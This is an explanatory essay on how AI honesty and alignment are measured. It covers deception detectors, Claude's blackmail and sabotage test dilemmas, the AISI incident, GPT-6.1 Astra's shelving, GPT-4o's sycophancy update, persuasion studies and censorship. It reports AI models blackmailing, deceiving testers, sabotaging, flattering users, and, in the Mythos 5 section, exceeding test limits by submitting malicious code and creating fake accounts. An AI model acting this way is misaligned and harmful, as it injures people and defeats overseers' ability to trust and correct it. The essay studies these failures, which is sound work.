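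A tester could instead measure guessing directly by counting how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. But this guess rate would not show how often users receive false answers, because it leaves out the questions the model gets right. Suppose one model answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, while another answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on a fifth of the rest. The first has a higher guess rate, 50% against 20%, but gives fewer false answers, 10 against 12. A model that refused to answer anything would also have a guess rate of zero, just as it would score 100% for truthfulness on TruthfulQA.

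### Telling lies from mistakes

A model that gets a birthday wrong has said something false, but it has not lied in the ordinary sense. Lying means saying something you believe is false in order to mislead the listener. Counting false statements is therefore a poor measure of deception, because it includes mistakes and misses cases where someone deceives using only true statements.

Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and colleagues describe a deception detector as a method that could predict when an AI is being "strategically deceptive" and need not rely on evidence from its behaviour. To test such a detector, researchers need examples already labelled as deceptive or honest, and to label them they need to know what the model believed.

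Suppose a model makes 100 false statements, of which 80 are mistakes and 20 are lies. If researchers label all 100 as lies, a detector that only spots falsehoods will get a perfect score, even though 80 of the statements it flags are mistakes. A company that used this detector to monitor a model would get mostly false alarms and might miss deception that uses only true statements.

One way to find out what a model believes is to ask it a question neutrally, then ask again in a setting that gives it a reason to answer differently. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment like this with 129 two-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%.

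So ignorance does not explain the wrong answers. But a score of 48.1% is close to chance, and a model determined to mislead the user could have chosen the wrong answer every time. The researchers traced much of the drop to a single internal signal associated with refusing requests, which made the model pay less attention to the correct answer. When they suppressed the signal, accuracy rose to 93%. The model may in effect have been refusing, and the two-answer format may have turned its refusals into errors. Anthropic presented the work as preliminary, but it shows how much investigation a single label can require, even when the questions are simple and the right answers are known.

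### Training on cases like the test

A company that has a test for bad behaviour can train its model on similar cases until the score improves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined what this achieves, using tests that put Claude in fictional dilemmas. In one, Claude reads company emails and learns that the man who is about to shut it down is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

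Researchers at Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples. They measured the text in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
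| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two methods did equally well on these tests. But Anthropic also runs automated audits that look for many other kinds of misconduct. Training on the advice reduced misbehaviour in the audits, while training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not. In the advice examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only helps them think it through, so the model could not do well on the tests simply by recognising a familiar situation.

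Training on other material that looked nothing like the tests also helped. After the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, few of which involved blackmail, its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train a model on cases that resemble its tests, because this can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". This had already happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that customers used. Anthropic trained it partly on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The researchers could see this only because they had kept some tests separate from the training. They add that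 even the audits cover a limited set of failures, so good results on both the tests and the audits do not prove that a model is safe.

Another study with links to Anthropic is more encouraging about benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception. The agents trained a model against several public benchmarks for each failure. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These fixes outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

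The two results may be compatible. A fix that has to work on several benchmarks at once is less likely to succeed because of a quirk in one of them. Chen and colleagues also chose failures that researchers already know how to measure, and they contrast these with harder tasks such as finding out what a model knows but does not say. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announced the study, called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", although common failures are easier to count.

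In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement based on experience rather than an experiment, but Lindsey has access to the models and little reason to exaggerate the company's difficulties.

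Lindsey also reports that a model's written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence about deception. Developers often monitor a model by reading what it writes before it answers, but newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. His team is therefore working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity. Anthropic already uses some of them to monitor its models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

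### A model that gave the right answer and attacked anyway

A serious case of this problem occurred in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

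Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most striking case.

Mythos 5 would have received credit for knowing that the attack was harmful on a test that only asked questions. Ren and colleagues found a similar split between moral knowledge and behaviour in 2024. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations, as the ETHICS benchmark requires, but behaved worse in the adventure games. They warned against relying on the distinction between knowledge and behaviour without measuring each case, as AISI's replays do.

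The case also shows how hard it can be to label a belief. During the attack, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people involved were simulated. When asked, it said they were real. If it believed its reasoning, it was badly mistaken about the facts, but if it believed its answer, it knowingly attacked a stranger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incident partly to "motivated reasoning", along with a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This is close to the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues had described five years earlier, although nobody has shown that training rewarded the model for believing its targets were simulated.

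Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning includes the claim that the situation is not real. That seems right, because an evaluator who excused every such case would be relying on the model's own account to decide whether it had failed.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Despite these weaknesses, companies may still act on alignment test results that are inconvenient. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

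When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a model it had expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so customers already had a strong new model. The company also set the standard and ran the tests itself, and outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether an older one would have passed.

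An imperfect test can still justify a decision like this. If a model deceives its testers, the company has found a real fault, even if nobody can say exactly what the model believed. A pass is much weaker evidence, because the model may have trained on similar cases, recognised the test or failed in a way the test did not cover. A company can therefore reasonably use the test to stop a release but not to declare a model safe.

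## What users come to believe, 2022 to today: sycophancy, persuasion and control of answers

A model can pass tests like these and still leave its users with worse beliefs, because tests of truthfulness usually check one answer at a time against the facts. A chatbot can encourage a foolish plan without stating anything false, or give twenty accurate arguments for one side of a dispute and none for the other. To find such effects, researchers have to study chatbot users as well as the answers.

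### Why training on approval produces agreement

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Much of it seems to come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that has been standard for chatbots since 2022. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer, and the company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

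If people tend to pick answers that agree with them, the reward model learns that tendency. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that answers matching a user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred in comparison data from Anthropic.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose a user states a false belief, and before this training the model agrees with a probability of *p*. If every agreeing answer earns a reward of *a* and every correction earns *c*, the probability of agreeing after training is:

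*p*e^(β*a*) / (*p*e^(β*a*) + (1 − *p*)e^(β*c*))

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the model agrees 40% of the time before this training, and agreeing earns 1 while correcting earns 0.5. The rate of agreement then rises to 64% when β is 2 and to 83% when β is 4. The bias comes from the unequal rewards rather than the training itself, because with equal rewards the rate would stay at 40%. A model that is already sure of the facts is fairly safe, since a starting rate of 1% rises to only 2.7% when β is 2.

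In practice, rewards vary from answer to answer, so a few agreeable answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. Rewards that favoured agreement were common in the researchers' experiments.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing, just large enough to stop training from making sycophancy worse. In the example, the penalty would be 0.5, and the model would still agree with the false belief 40% of the time, as it did before the training. The method applies only to false beliefs, so somebody has to decide which beliefs are false. That is easy when a user has made a mistake in arithmetic, but much harder when a user asks whether to leave her husband.

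### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of its model GPT-4o in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained what had gone wrong.

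OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and given it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The company weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

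The A/B test was a poor check because it measured almost the same thing as the new reward. A model trained to win users' approval will usually do well on a test of whether users approve. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

That Sunday, OpenAI changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let some users try certain updates early. It also promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. Until then, OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress.

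Consistent with that promise, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because of deception. But deception is easier to recognise as a fault than an answer that users enjoy.

### What flattery does to judgement

Early studies of sycophancy mostly used questions with a right answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied requests for personal advice, which often have no right answer. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

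Cheng and colleagues described a harder test in a preprint of October 2025. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all from people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models said the person was not at fault in 51% of cases. Reddit users are not an authority on ethics, but someone who consulted only the chatbot would often not have learned that most of them disagreed with its answer.

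In a further experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was less ready to take their side. On seven-point scales, the sycophantic group rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic chatbot also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain the difference.

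Yet people rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality, trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on their ratings would produce more of the behaviour that had made them less willing to apologise. Fact-checking would not help much either, because a sentence such as "You did what is right for you" contains no factual claim to check.

This experiment measured people's intentions straight after the conversation. It compared two chatbots but had no group without a chatbot, so some of the difference could come from the less flattering version making people feel guiltier than they deserved.

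Accurate answers can mislead in a similar way. In a classic puzzle, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to work out the rule. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers going up", and a chatbot offers 8, 10, 12, which also fits. The person becomes more confident but has learned nothing, because the real rule might be "any numbers going up". Only an example such as 3, 5, 7 would distinguish the two rules. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people had to discover a rule. A popular chatbot with its default settings made them more confident but brought them no closer to the truth.

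In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot. The less sycophantic one turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones.

The main evidence on the other side is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people. Advice from an ordinary chatbot clearly moved people away from their initial leanings, even though the chatbot was somewhat sycophantic. The effect disappeared when the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic. Ordinary chatbots may therefore do less harm than the experiments on flattery suggest, perhaps because even a flattering adviser mentions things a person had not considered. The two findings are compatible, since someone choosing between options may be easier to persuade than someone who feels wronged by a friend.

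Telling users that chatbots can be sycophantic might help. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who reason perfectly from the evidence they receive. In a "delusional spiral", the user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns with a stronger version. Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic fell into such spirals much less often, but some still did. These informed users quickly noticed extreme flattery and stopped trusting it, so a moderately sycophantic chatbot could be harder to guard against. The experiments on inoculation found that people forget warnings, so real users are likely to do worse than simulated ones.

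### Chatbots that argue a case

A sycophantic chatbot follows the user's opinion, but people can also instruct a chatbot to change that opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. In the treatment groups, the model was instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the treatment groups' ratings with those of a control group.

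The conversation shifted opinions by 9.4 points in the average condition. Conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. In a follow-up with GPT-4o one month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Giving a model personal information so that it could tailor its arguments to each person added less than one point to its persuasive effect, though many people had feared this kind of persuasion. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told simply to be as persuasive as possible.

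That instruction also made some models less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points. Conversations with that combination contained 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

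The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A company could therefore remove every falsehood and still have a chatbot that moves people towards whatever position its operator chooses. An accuracy test would correctly show an improvement, but it would not measure the chatbot's influence.

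*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people at persuasion. The AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare, and it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Its advantage came from the volume of text it produced. When the researchers limited the AI to messages about as long and as slow as the debaters' own, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

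People could hardly tell when the AI was wrong. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt it had lied or made things up. A company that relied on complaints would therefore learn little about how often its model misled users.

Among participants contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants had also agreed to take part in a study and typically talked with the AI for 14 minutes, which few people would choose to do with a political campaign's chatbot. But many people already use chatbots every day, and nobody knows how hundreds of short conversations affect them.

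### Persuading people out of false beliefs

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A chatbot then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

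This result is stronger than that of most treatments that give everyone the same lesson. It may have lasted because the chatbot replied to each person's own reasons, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots argued about issues that many participants may not have thought much about. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) later obtained similar reductions with 955 people. Whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert made no significant difference, so the evidence seems to matter more than people's trust in machines.

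But chatbots can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, according to research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. Whether a chatbot weakens or strengthens these beliefs depends on its instructions, and an operator who wants to spread a conspiracy theory will instruct it to argue for the theory.

### How companies classify persuasion

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the abilities they consider most dangerous and what they will do if a model acquires them. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. In April 2025, days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations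 of influence operations.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025. The category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

OpenAI had a reasonable case, because a framework of this kind needs a threshold and it is hard to say how many points of attitude change would amount to a catastrophe. However, a company has to test for a listed danger before it releases a model, while it can enforce a ban on political campaigning only after it catches someone breaking it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both companies signed in 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among the risks they must assess.

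Neither approach deals well with sycophancy. The GPT-4o update was not unusually good at changing minds, and nobody was misusing it. OpenAI acknowledged that the safety tests that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user".

### When the operator is a censor

An AI that tries to do what its operator wants is aligned by Christiano's definition, even if the operator is a censor. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that alignment methods are therefore "dual-use". A method that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre.

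They describe three stages at which a developer can do this. Filtering the text a model learns from can remove knowledge of an event, but the developer has to train the model from scratch. Later training can teach the model to refuse certain subjects or favour certain opinions. Hidden instructions and filters on finished answers are the cheapest method, and the developer can change them immediately, but they leave the model's knowledge intact.

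Their main example is China, whose rules have required AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" since August 2023. The regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse to answer. About half of the questions it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Financial Times journalists watched one Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of President Xi and then replace it with a refusal.

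These lists work like any other safety benchmark, and a model that passes is safe by the regulator's definition. An ordinary test of truthfulness would not reveal the problem. TruthfulQA, for example, would score a model as fully truthful if it refused every question about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

Ball and Hackemann also discuss X's model, Grok. Soon after Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with, the model's tone changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions. Some of the changes led it to praise Hitler. A model can even censor information without its developer intending it. Western models leave out some information when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the text available in that language.

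Much of this evidence comes from press reports. It shows that censors use alignment methods, but not how much these methods have added to censorship. China controlled newspapers and search engines long before chatbots, and it can block foreign models. The definition of misuse is also broad, since it includes serving the private interests of a few powerful actors at users' expense. Critics could argue that much ordinary advertising does this too.

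Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, since it also prevents serious harm. They recommend outside audits, competition between models, and benchmarks that measure what a model suppresses. Competition would help readers in Berlin more than readers in Beijing. A suppression benchmark could be useful in both places, but its designers would have to decide what a complete answer contains, which people disagree about more than whether an answer is false.

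*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey of 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans about adjusting AI's answers. Adjustments for accuracy and safety had the most support. People were more cautious about adjustments to reduce bias or promote a better society, especially in Germany. But a censor can describe almost any restriction as a matter of safety, so support for "safety" is weak evidence of which restrictions people would accept.

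### What platform-safety staff recognise

People who worked on safety at social media companies often say that AI companies are repeating their history. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by someone who worked on generative AI at Meta, compares the job to going through fifteen years of moderation decisions all at once. It argues that platforms spent those years asking whether a post should stay up or come down, when they should have asked what kind of information they wanted people to see. A chatbot's developer has to answer that second question, because there is no post to remove and somebody has to decide what the answer should contain.

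It is a better question, but it gives the company more power. A company whose own product writes the answers can't leave judgements of truth to outside fact-checkers in the way Facebook could. The essay's writer now works for a firm that evaluates models, and so has a stake in companies seeking outside judgement.

Ravi Iyer, who also worked at Meta, describes a measurement problem in a podcast interview, *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025). His team counted how often people saw posts that broke the hate speech rules, and got the number very low, partly because "we had defined the problem". Users still complained of harm the rules did not cover. For example, "nice sweater" breaks no rule but may be part of a bullying campaign. Iyer would rather ask people whether someone has bullied them.

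That is a good way to measure bullying, because the victim usually knows about it. It would work much less well for sycophancy or persuasion. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the chatbot that flattered them, and Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could not tell which conversations contained false claims. To measure these harms, a company has to compare what users believe with an outside standard, or compare groups of users who received different versions of the model.

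Iyer's other lesson applies more directly. He says the "original sin" of social media is the belief that a product becomes more valuable the more people use it. He thinks AI companies have the same incentive, since compliments bring users back. An AI company that judged its models by engagement, as Facebook did, would probably discard the less flattering ones.

Others think AI companies are organised badly. In the same interview, David Sullivan, who leads an industry body for trust and safety, says that the teams working on catastrophic risks, on bias and on trust and safety do not talk to one another enough. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) draws on her experience at TikTok. She wants child development experts, for instance, to help design children's products from the start, instead of only testing them near the end.

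In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, say that AI companies' rules are thin. Meta's published policy for its AI ran to just over three pages, compared with about 80 for posts on its platforms. The comparison is a little unfair, because AI companies also write separate documents about how a model should behave. Carozza and Nossel also demand that users be able to object to a false or harmful answer and get a reply. This seems sensible, and social media platforms already offer something similar.

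### Who tests the model

Vykhrest and the other former platform staff also criticise red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make a model fail. They mostly want companies to bring in more kinds of expertise. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), Gillespie, Shaw, Gray and Suh of Microsoft Research see the same parallels between red-teaming and early content moderation, but they also ask who decides what counts as harm and how the work affects the people who do it.

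Platforms at first relied on their own engineers to spot harmful posts, and the engineers often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. AI companies also began with their own staff. OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, but most came from cybersecurity or trust and safety. For an early project, Anthropic hired several hundred untrained workers online to try to make its chatbot behave badly and to judge the results.

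Employees may find it hard to refuse such work, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from speaking publicly about what they find. Testers also spend their days producing violent or hateful material. Moderators spent their days looking at such material, and platforms overlooked the psychological harm to them for years. The essay is a set of observations rather than a study, and it says that companies give outsiders little opportunity to find out how common these problems are.

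Red-teaming can also miss harms to what users believe. A tester who plays the adversary asks for something forbidden and sees whether the model provides it. But when a user asks whether they were right to shout at their sister, the question is reasonable, and any harm comes from a pleasant answer. A tester could look for this, but would have to play an ordinary user over many conversations and know what good advice would have been.

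### Rules for protecting users' judgement

Companies have tried to protect users' independence through the rules they write for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update went out. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude has a section on people's "epistemic autonomy", their ability to reason and reach conclusions for themselves. It warns against manipulation and unhealthy dependence, but says people can rely on an AI as they would on a good doctor, provided that the AI is reliable and they would notice if it stopped being so. It also says something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing a person in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing.

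Such rules need judgement, and lawmakers have difficulty simplifying them. AB 1064, a 2025 California bill on chatbots for children, would have required companion chatbots to put factual accuracy before the user's beliefs and preferences. Kevin Frazier, who hosted the *Scaling Laws* interview, objected that a child may enjoy hearing that Santa is real. Iyer replied that some harmful patterns are already well known. To create a feeling of intimacy in the laboratory, psychologists have people compliment each other and share personal stories, and chatbots do both. Iyer is helping to write a design code that covers such habits, and a developer could check for them without settling what is true.

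There is little evidence so far that written rules protect users' judgement. The GPT-4o case shows that they can fail, and OpenAI concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and that strong tests are also needed. Anthropic's experiments with documents about Claude's constitution tested the model's conduct, not its effect on users' beliefs. *Invisible Saboteurs* and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that a less sycophantic chatbot can leave people with better judgement, at least for a short time, but they don't show that a written rule will produce such a chatbot.

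A company could find out by giving one large group of users a model trained with the rule and another a model trained without it. After several months, it could ask both groups factual questions and have them judge new problems without the chatbot's help. The company would have to be willing to keep the rule if the users whose model was trained with it did better but liked their chatbot less.
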